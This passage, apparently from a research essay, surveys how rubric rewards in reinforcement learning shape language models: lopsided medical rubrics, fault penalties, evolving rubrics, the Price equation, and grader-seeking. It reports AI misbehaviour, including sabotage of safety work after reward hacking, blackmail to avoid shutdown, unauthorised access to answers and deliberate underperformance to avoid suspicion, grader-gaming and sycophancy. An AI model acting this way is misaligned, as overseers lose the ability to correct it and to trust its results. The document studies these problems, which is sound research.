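Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics included too little about faults. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

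| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
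| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

With a rubric like this, adding a sentence might earn credit and will seldom lose any. For example, the policy learned to include far more safety disclaimers, yet the judges without rubrics rated its responses as slightly less safe.

Longer responses also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through eight stages of training and compared responses only with others to the same prompt. Pooling the prompts would have been misleading, because hard questions tend to produce both low rubric scores and many errors. When a response met more presence-based criteria, it tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01).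 The policy's individual claims were therefore about as reliable as before, but a patient who read the whole reply would come across more false ones.

This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. Rubric scores, length and false claims all rose during the same training run, and the researchers did not train a second policy on more balanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

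They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They describe the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But that balance can't explain why the ratings fell less, because the policy was the same one, trained on the same lopsided rubrics, and the judges who gave the overall ratings didn't see HealthBench's criteria.

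### Could a reader have noticed beforehand?

Anyone with the rubrics could have found this imbalance before training began, whereas a judge's mistakes appear only when it grades something. The 12,519 medical training prompts have about 26 criteria each, or roughly 320,000 in total, but an auditor wouldn't need to read them all. They could sort one criterion from each of 400 randomly chosen prompts and usually estimate the share of each kind to within about three percentage points.

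The auditor would have to sort the criteria by meaning. A search for negative weights would find nothing, because every weight in this collection is positive, even for criteria about faults, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria".

Rezaei and colleagues described the general problem seven months earlier. In their example, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that mentions this and adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same score as one without that fact.

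It is less clear what the auditor should have predicted from the count. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria to explain a decline they had already found, so they did not test a forecast. An auditor could sensibly have guessed from the count that responses would get longer, but not how much longer, or whether the extra content would do more harm than good. Rezaei and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on human-written rubrics that they also describe as focused on desirable qualities. A judge that wasn't given those rubrics preferred the trained model's response on 62.2% of general prompts. The two studies used different rubrics, prompts and judging instructions, so we can't tell which difference explains the opposite result.

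The count also would not have shown what form the padding would take. Ryu and colleagues asked a policy trained on the same medical collection whether allergies cause coughing. It answered, wished the user well and signed off as "Qwen". It then added a note and signed off again, wrote a more detailed answer to the same question, signed off a third time, and started a guide to medication.

Gaps in individual rubrics are harder to find. If one rubric out of 12,519 fails to penalise a dangerous drug combination, the totals don't visibly change. Someone with medical knowledge would have to read that rubric and think of the missing item. Even experts can list only the faults they foresee. Rezaei and colleagues reproduce a chemist's rubric for making a compound from glyoxal, with 14 rewards and 6 penalties, including ten points off for a molecule that cannot exist. A policy can still make a mistake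 that none of the six penalties covers.

### Adding penalties

If lopsided rubrics cause the decline, penalising faults more heavily should reduce it. Ryu and colleagues tested several ways to do this with the same medical collection and base model. GPT-5.4 compared each policy with the base model, using Mahmoud and colleagues' judging instructions.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Wins against base model | Average length (characters) |
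|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria about faults | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| New criteria added during training | 38.7% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| FORK, the researchers' own method | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of a response to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but they barely helped. Raising the weights of absence-based criteria didn't help much either, though it is the obvious correction for an auditor to recommend after counting them. An auditor can therefore find the imbalance by reading the criteria, but can't tell from them how to fix it.

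The way GRPO uses scores suggests an explanation, though Ryu and colleagues did not test it. A criterion that all the responses to a prompt fail has no effect on training, whatever its weight. Long responses will nearly always fail a rule that every part must be necessary. An all-or-nothing criterion also gives the same penalty for one false claim as for ten. Adding a criterion against self-evaluation worked better for He and colleagues, perhaps because that fault was narrow and some responses didn't have it.

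FORK charges for each bad sentence. It combines the ordinary rubric score *R* with a precision score *P*, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. In its simplest version, the reward is

$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a response has ten sentences, five of them necessary and correct, and a rubric score of 0.36. Its FORK reward is 0.42. The policy then adds ten more sentences, only one of which is useful, and the rubric score rises to 0.38. Under an ordinary rubric this is an improvement, but *P* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the FORK reward falls to 0.34.

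The judging instructions in the table emphasise the same qualities that FORK rewards, so they might have exaggerated its advantage. But the FORK policy did even better under the instructions from Rezaei and colleagues, winning 84.8% of comparisons.

FORK applies the same precision rule to every prompt, so an auditor only has to read it once. But the rule counts a sentence as necessary only if the sentence helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric's author forgot an important warning, a response that includes the warning gets no credit for it and may lose points for padding. The judge also decides, for each response, how much a sentence must contribute to count as necessary, so the exact threshold isn't written anywhere.

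Some developers use a veto instead. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, one confirmed "pitfall" cancels the credit for the answer and for every positive criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a response earns nothing if it fails an essential criterion or gets stuck repeating itself. Under these rules, extra content can't make up for a fault. A reader can easily see which faults are disqualifying, but someone still has to list them.

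### Criteria written by experts

Better rubric writers might leave out fewer criteria. Rezaei and colleagues compared rubrics written by people with rubrics that the language model o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. Policies trained on the human rubrics beat the base model on 62.2% of general prompts, compared with 52.8% for policies trained on o3-mini's rubrics. On expert science and mathematics problems, the figures were 51.8% and 46.4%.

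*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at the data company Surge AI write criteria. The experts first read several responses to a prompt and state in their own words what the user wants and why. For example, a user might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, but one based on the user's intent would not.

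The experts then test each criterion on the judge. They grade a response by hand, check that the judge agrees, edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check again. One criterion was that a poet should avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The experts rewrote the criterion to specify what poetic alliteration is.

Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 of these criteria. On new prompts, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Their reward formula has a separate term for penalties, which they set to zero in this run. Some of the ordinary criteria may still forbid things, as the one about alliteration does.

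The researchers also read a sample of responses from before and after training and saw no systematic decline in quality, but they give no figures. The model also improved on two outside benchmarks, both of which grade against criteria. The problem in the medical policy was exposed when strong judges rated the responses without the rubrics. None of these tests repeats that comparison, so we don't know whether writing for intent prevents the problem.

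The experts' restatements of intent could still help auditors. With the stent rubric, an auditor has to guess why the location question is worth five points. If developers kept a sentence or two about what the patient needs, the auditor could check the criteria against it and look for what is missing.

### Rubrics that change during training

Other researchers add criteria based on the policy's responses. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, a language model compares eight of the policy's current responses to a prompt with responses from an earlier version. It looks for differences the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into about eight new criteria, which are added to the human-written rubric for that update. On general prompts, this raised the policy's win rate from 62.2% to 68.2%.

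The same approach helped much less in the tests by Ryu and colleagues, where the policy still lost to the base model almost nine times out of ten. The new criteria may explain why. For the glyoxal question, one version of the method produced 13 of them, most of which again reward the policy for including more. One rewards a concise response, but others reward monitoring procedures, purification steps, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up production.

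In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research reports from web searches, using about 9,000 prompts. Each prompt has permanent criteria set before training. A language model wrote these from search results for about 5,000 prompts, and the other 4,000 or so kept their existing criteria from the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues. At every training step, the system adds positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. It then deletes added criteria on which all responses score the same, and keeps those on which scores vary most. The changing criteria improved average benchmark scores by up to two points.

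Deleting criteria on which every response scores the same saves money and doesn't change the current update, but it can mislead an auditor. Suppose a penalty for copying works so well that every response avoids it, and the system then deletes the penalty. The final rubric lists only the criteria on which the policy's last responses still differed, so someone who reads it won't learn that the penalty shaped the policy.

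Changing rubrics also produce far more text. Rezaei and colleagues trained for three passes through 1,500 general prompts, so their method would have written about 36,000 temporary criteria on top of the 15,528 permanent ones. Mistakes can easily go unnoticed in a collection that size. In the paper's example, the criteria that a second version of the method lists for the glyoxal question are about protecting human neurons. Perhaps the researchers printed the wrong list, or the software attached it to the wrong prompt. The mismatch is easy to spot, but only by reading the question and the criteria together.

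In *EvoRubric* (2026), the model that proposes new criteria is trained with rewards, and another model decides which proposals to accept. An auditor would have to examine what the proposing model had learned as well as what the policy had learned.

A changing rubric is a poor basis for predicting a policy's behaviour because most of its criteria are written during training. An auditor could read the instructions for writing new criteria, but would have to guess what those criteria will be. The reward is also harder to monitor, since a score of 0.6 in the first week and the same score in the second may reflect different criteria.

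But auditors can learn things from new criteria that they can't learn from a fixed rubric, because new criteria respond to what the policy has done. If a penalty for copying first appears at step 300, the policy had probably begun copying in some responses by then. A dated log of every criterion, with the responses that prompted it, would give auditors a list of suspected habits to check. Shao and colleagues have released their code, data and rubrics, so other researchers could make such a log and test whether auditors who see it find more faults than those who see only the final rubric.

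## Can a policy acquire traits that no criterion names?

Suppose the developers of the stent rubric fix every problem described so far by correcting the weights, penalising false statements and using a judge that makes no mistakes. The policy can still pick up traits that aren't in the rubric. If the replies that score well happen to open with compliments, training makes compliments more common, even though they earn no points.

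The rubric also applies only to the prompts used in training. If those prompts all come from heart patients, a policy that asks every patient where they live earns the same reward as one that asks only heart patients. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of gap in over 100 training pipelines, in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence. Because reinforcement learning agents often pursue unintended goals in unfamiliar settings, they then observed the agents in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training.

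### The Price equation

Soubki and colleagues use a formula from evolutionary biology to describe how a trait spreads during training. George Price published it in 1970 to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait, such as height, in a population from one generation to the next. Here the population is all the responses a model might write, and each training step produces a new generation by making some responses more likely and others less likely.

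Let $p_t(x,y)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ with response $y$ at training step $t$, and let $s_t(x,y)$ measure how much of a trait the response shows. For a simple trait, the score is 1 if the response has it and 0 if not. The trait's level in the model is the average score, $T_t=\mathbb{E}[s_t]$. The weight $\omega=p_{t+1}/p_t$ is the factor by which one training step multiplies a response's probability, so a weight of 1.2 means the response became 20% more likely.

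The level after the step is the average of the new trait scores under the new probabilities, which equals the average of $\omega s_{t+1}$ under the old ones. The change is therefore

$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega\,s_{t+1}]-\mathbb{E}[s_t]$$

Writing the new score as the old one plus its change, $s_{t+1}=s_t+\Delta s$, gives

$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega\,s_t]-\mathbb{E}[s_t]+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

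Probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average weight is exactly 1. This makes the first two terms equal to the covariance of the weight and the trait:

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s_t)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance is positive when responses with the trait gain probability on average, and negative when they lose it. The last term covers changes in the trait score of a given response. It is zero for any trait of the text, such as opening with a compliment, because the text is the same whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, since training may change how the model represents the same text.

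In a hypothetical example, the policy has four equally likely replies to the stent patient. The two that ask where the patient lives also open with "Great question!"

| Reply | Reward | Opens with a compliment | Weight | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for location, gives a frequency | 0.8 | yes | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.300 |
| Asks for location | 0.5 | yes | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
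| Gives a frequency | 0.3 | no | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Notes that guidelines vary | 0.2 | no | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.200 |

Before the step, half of the replies open with a compliment. Afterwards, the share is 0.300 + 0.275 = 0.575. The equation gives the same increase. The average of weight times trait is (1.2 + 1.1)/4 = 0.575, and subtracting the old share of 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.075. The share rises even though no criterion mentions compliments and the judge grades all four replies correctly.

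A single step changes little, but the effect accumulates. If each further step multiplied the four probabilities by the same factors and rescaled them to add up to 1, about 95% of replies would open with a compliment after ten steps. In practice, the policy might also start to ask for the location without a compliment. Those replies would score just as well, so the compliment would lose its advantage.

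No step changes how often each prompt occurs, so the weights average 1 for every prompt separately, and the covariance comes entirely from differences between responses to the same prompt. A trait therefore doesn't spread just because it is common on easy prompts, where all responses score well. So OpenAI's comparison of responses to the same task was a sensible way to look for the source of ChatGPT's goblins.

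Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training still makes it more or less common by shifting probability between responses. They compare this to an experiment by the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes only for tameness in 1959. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Hitchhiking differs from reward hacking because the trait need not raise the score.

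### The same reward with opposite results

The Price equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any training step and no experiment could refute it. Experiments can still test whether researchers can estimate the covariance accurately from a limited sample of responses, and measure how much untargeted traits change in practice.

Soubki and colleagues began with a simulated policy that chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of being rewarded, and some actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. The researchers varied only how common the trait was at the start and how it correlated with quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany low quality. The reward function was the same in both cases, so reading it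 would not have shown whether the trait would become more or less common.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control group, each prompt included a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else. A program checked the answers, so no judge could misapply the criterion.

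To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 new questions, each with two wrong suggestions. The score is how often the model chose a wrong answer when the user suggested it, minus how often it chose that answer when the user suggested the other one. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
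|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

The control models learned the arithmetic, answering 99% of questions correctly when shown no suggestion. In the group whose suggestions were right 75% of the time, two runs settled on copying them. Always copying earns an average reward of 0.75 in that group, less than doing the arithmetic would have earned.

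One likely explanation is that copying was the better strategy early on. Suppose the untrained model gets 40% of the sums right when it works them out. Copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time then earns more, so training reinforces copying. Once all eight responses to a question copy the suggestion, they get the same score, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* calls the way such early advantages can grow "rich-get-richer dynamics".

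An auditor who read the criterion would have learned only that correct answers earn a point. To suspect sycophancy, they would also have needed to know how often the users in the training prompts were right. Even then, they could not have been sure whether the policy had become sycophantic, because runs with the same criterion, the same kind of questions and equally accurate user suggestions could end with opposite habits. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs.

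The estimates from the Price equation were accurate. At the end of training, the average estimate for each setting was within 0.016 of the measured change in sycophancy. But calculating a weight requires the model from both before and after the training step, so Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened. They don't claim that it can forecast a training run.

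### Traits inside the network

The second language model experiment comes closer to a forecast. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. They used it to split the activity of one layer of Qwen3.5-2B-Base into 32,768 features. Before training the model on school-level word problems, they measured how each feature's activity correlated with correct answers. They then tracked the five features with the strongest positive correlations, the five with the strongest negative correlations and five with almost no correlation.

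Over 20 training steps, the features that had correlated with correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that had correlated with wrong answers became less active. The neutral features stayed near their starting levels overall. The direction of change could therefore mostly be predicted from the untrained model, but its size and timing could not, because features with similar starting correlations followed different paths. Most of the change happened in the first three to five steps, though the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

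The ten correlated features were the most extreme out of thousands, so the experiment doesn't show how predictive a weaker correlation would be. The researchers also left the features unlabelled because they only needed to follow the numbers, so an auditor couldn't tell which traits had spread. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the term for changing trait scores at zero, but they acknowledge that developers could rarely do this in a real training run.

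### Finding the pressure behind a trait

Even an exact covariance doesn't explain why high-scoring responses have a trait. In the stent example, the share of compliments might rise by 0.075 because the judge likes compliments, because they accompany questions about location, or because they appear in longer replies that meet more criteria. A developer would correct the judge in the first case but limit length in the last.

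*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a method intended to answer this further question. The paper is by a team from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The method aims to identify and measure the separate "training pressures" that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. It uses the Price equation to separate changes in the probabilities of responses from changes in the trait scores of those responses. The team tested the method on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They argue that measurements would also help researchers settle disagreements about why traits spread, which currently rest mostly on qualitative arguments.

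Soubki and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for traits that developers have already noticed: subtracting a penalty for them from the reward. This would turn an unnamed trait into a readable criterion, but developers can't write a criterion for a trait that no one has noticed.

### Misconduct that spreads from reward hacking

Soubki and colleagues measured traits on the same kind of task that they used for training. Other researchers have found changes in behaviour far from the training task. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model that learns a narrow form of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful advice or deceive people in unrelated conversations.

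Reward hacking can lead a policy to acquire traits that no criterion names. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks, then trained them with reinforcement learning in environments where those hacks worked. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, who summarize this work in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, report that the models reliably learned to exploit the reward. At about the same point in training, the models began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work.

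A careful reader of the reward might have spotted the loophole, since the reward favoured the hack. Sabotage is harder to foresee, because the hack would have earned just as much reward without it. The sabotage appeared at about the same time as the cheating, which suggests that learning to cheat changed the models more broadly, though the timing alone doesn't prove this.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change what the model is told about cheating. In inoculation prompting, developers instruct a model to misbehave during training, and it then misbehaves less when the instruction is absent. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that an intervention of this kind reduced the misalignment that followed from reward hacking. The method changes the training prompt but not the reward, so an auditor who compared only the reward criteria of a run with it and a run without it would see no difference.

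Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as one mechanism for emergent misalignment. The Price equation still holds for prompts unlike those in training, but the link between reward and weight is much looser for them. No judge scores the model's answers to those prompts during training, so the answers' probabilities change only because the same parameters produce all of the model's behaviour. Knowing which traits accompany high scores in the training data may therefore be of little help in predicting how the model behaves on other prompts.

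### Good behaviour that spreads

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour could spread in the same way. They had a language model write conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering, to test fifteen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction by people). Each conversation came with its own criteria. In one conversation, a user can't find a clinical trial of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier. The criteria reward a response that clearly retracts the claim and doesn't invent other citations.

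The researchers replaced 5% of the data in a standard reinforcement learning run with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for equally long on standard data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of these conversations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

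In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 other evaluations, including several unrelated to health. For all the scores below, higher means better conduct.

| Evaluation | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
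| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. Anyone who read criteria about turmeric and medication withdrawal would have had little reason to predict that the model would cheat less in code.

The content of the criteria did matter. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original criteria, but none did when the researchers kept the same multi-domain conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. This is good evidence for the supporters of readable rewards, since a reader could have guessed from criteria about honesty that the model would become more honest, though not how far the effect would reach.

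Some of the other changes are harder to connect with the criteria. The model's score on a test of realistic software engineering rose from 23.4% to 30.5%. Its refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues had deliberately chosen situations in which a blanket refusal would not be a good response. The increase in refusals may be a side effect of the model learning to answer more cautiously, though they did not test this. To check whether refusals explained the improvements, they counted only cases where neither model refused, and the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

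The model might also have become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic or similar sources, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The new model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points. So at least part of the improvement seems to carry over to ordinary use, but the average across all 53 evaluations may overstate it.

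The new model was also harder to prompt into misbehaving. When the researchers added a prompt telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144 for the standard model and from 0.455 to 0.336 for the new one. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt asking for careful medical advice. The new model was also more resistant when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical advice, but they compared it with a model that had had no reinforcement learning, so some of that resistance may come from long reinforcement learning of any kind.

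### A replication that worked on one model

OpenAI has not released its training conversations, so outsiders can't check what the full set of criteria rewarded. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version with open models and synthetic data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt.

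The main results held up. The model improved on the beneficial traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks, and resisted prompts that asked it to adopt a harmful persona. But the effects were much weaker when Samyani and Jozdien tried the method on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest that the synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

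Under either explanation, an auditor would need to know the starting model to tell how much a set of criteria will change a policy. If a model already retracts false claims on almost every rollout, the criterion for retracting them has little to reinforce, so a lack of improvement would be weak evidence of whether the criterion was well written. Samyani and Jozdien have published their code, data and model checkpoints, so other researchers can examine the starting models, training data and trained policies together.

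### Passing the test without changing much else

Good behaviour does not always generalise. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a fault that Anthropic had found in earlier models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its own misconduct on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that some of the benefits of explaining the reasons for good conduct lasted through later reinforcement learning.

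A model that passes the test after training on similar cases may have become more ethical in general, learned to avoid blackmail in stories about engineers, or learned to guess what its grader rewards. Neither the test score nor a criterion that simply forbids blackmail can distinguish these possibilities. The separate audits could, because they put the model in situations the training had not covered.

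In OpenAI's health experiment, by contrast, a narrow set of conversations did change behaviour in very different settings, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The two teams used different models, data and training methods, and a dilemma with one clearly forbidden action may teach a model less than conversations that require judgment. No one has yet compared the two kinds of data in otherwise identical training runs. For now, auditors have to measure how far the effects of training spread in each case.

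Teaching one value can also change another. Arora, Schluter and colleagues note in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* that developers train models on text expressing traits such as empathy and curiosity to make them more pleasant and useful, but that some values can make a model more sycophantic or addictive. If a particular model's empathetic replies also tend to be flattering, a criterion that rewards empathy might seem harmless to a reader who doesn't know this.

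### What to check in the starting model

An auditor therefore needs to know both the criteria and which traits accompany high-scoring responses in the starting model. This model, which Geodesic calls the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint", has learned from its original training on text and from imitating example answers, but has not yet undergone heavy reinforcement learning.

Auditors could have this model write several responses to each prompt and score them before training, as in the forecasts of rubric training discussed earlier. If they also measured a list of traits in each response, they could estimate the covariance. They don't have the weights yet, but they can use the rewards instead. In the stent example, the four rewards average 0.45, and the covariance between the reward and opening with a compliment is (0.8 + 0.5)/4 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.1. Because this is positive, auditors would expect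 compliments to become more common at first.

The same calculation should have revealed the risk of sycophancy in the arithmetic experiment. If the starting model did sums badly, responses that followed a mostly correct suggestion would have scored higher than those that didn't. Soubki and colleagues did not run this check in advance for sycophancy, but the features they tracked give some reason to expect that it would predict the direction of the change correctly.

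The check works only for traits that someone thinks to measure. It is also unreliable for rare traits, because a few hundred responses may contain no examples, and a trait can't hitchhike on responses that don't contain it. The associations can also change. An estimate from the starting model soon becomes outdated if the policy starts asking for the location without a compliment. Auditors would need to repeat the calculation on saved checkpoints, in line with Soubki and colleagues' advice that developers track unwanted traits throughout training.

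The starting model's traits depend on its earlier training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* followed the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct through its training stages. Two stages of imitating example answers made the model safer, as measured partly by how often it refused, and a later stage of learning from preferred and rejected answers made it less safe. An auditor who tested the model just before that later stage would have judged it safer than it was afterward.

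Developers can't always remove an inherited trait by deleting the examples that seem to teach it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, that a version of Google's Gemini had learned by imitating another model's answers. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing that model's answers with a different model's removed these habits, but dropping the same prompts from the training data did not. An auditor therefore needs to know which model wrote the example answers, as well as what they contain.

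Auditors can look for unanticipated traits by testing a trained policy against criteria it was not trained on. *Side Effects of Character Training* takes several models, each trained on a different written constitution, and evaluates every model on all of the constitutions. Most of the models acquired the character their own constitution describes, and auditors can use the scores on the other constitutions to find unintended changes. A developer could do the same with rubrics, for example by scoring a policy on a legal advice rubric before and after training it on medical criteria.

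## Does the policy pursue the criterion or the grader's approval?

Scoring a policy on extra criteria still shows only how it behaves during a test. Suppose two policies give identical replies, both asking the stent patient where they live. The first asks because good advice depends on the answer, and the second because it expects a judge to give points for the question. Both earn the same score on every criterion, so training does not favor the first. They would behave differently only if the second policy believed that judges no longer rewarded the question, or that no judge would see the reply.

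### The agent that ran past the coin

Two different goals can earn the same reward in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right and became good at them. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

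The reward was easy to read and no judge misapplied it, but the training levels never separated the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that more varied levels solved the problem. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could collect coins placed anywhere.

This remedy may not work on a policy that seeks its grader's approval. Moving the coin makes running right a worse strategy, but changing the criteria doesn't make approval-seeking worse, because the policy can aim for the new criteria. As long as it correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it scores as well as a policy that pursues the developers' aims.

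### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency *reward-seeking* and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be anything that evaluates the model, such as a judge during training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor after release. A model may be reward-seeking on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

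Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, and a model can do either without the other. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward by circling the lagoon, but it had no concept of a grader. A language model might learn to mark every difficult software test as "skip" without thinking about who scores the result. A reward-seeking model, however, may never cheat if it believes that its grader penalises cheating. The policies that praised their own responses in the experiments by He and colleagues may have been trying to influence the judge, or they may just have picked up phrases that tended to score well.

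Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals its motive. In one test, a user asked a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

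A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is pursuing the grader's approval, though. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted on the grader's preference in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model did so without mentioning the grader. Monitors of a model's internal activity have also detected signs of grader awareness that did not appear in its written reasoning.

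Researchers could instead state a grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models may recognise the test. When a user's preference conflicted with a grader's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the user's style. It may have done so to help the user, or because it predicted that the real grader would reward siding with the user.

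### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by changing what a model believes before the test. They trained it on invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos, written as though certain facts were true. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a feature with two incompatible options. For example, a Python program can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop.
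2. Generate documents about what the grader and another authority prefer. Each preference gets about 4,600 documents. They describe what the authorities want but never how AI models respond, so the model can't simply imitate an example.
3. Train two copies of the model. For the first, the documents describe a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops. For the second, they describe the reverse.
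4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The difference between the two counts is the *grader gap*, a name the researchers use in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog:

$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

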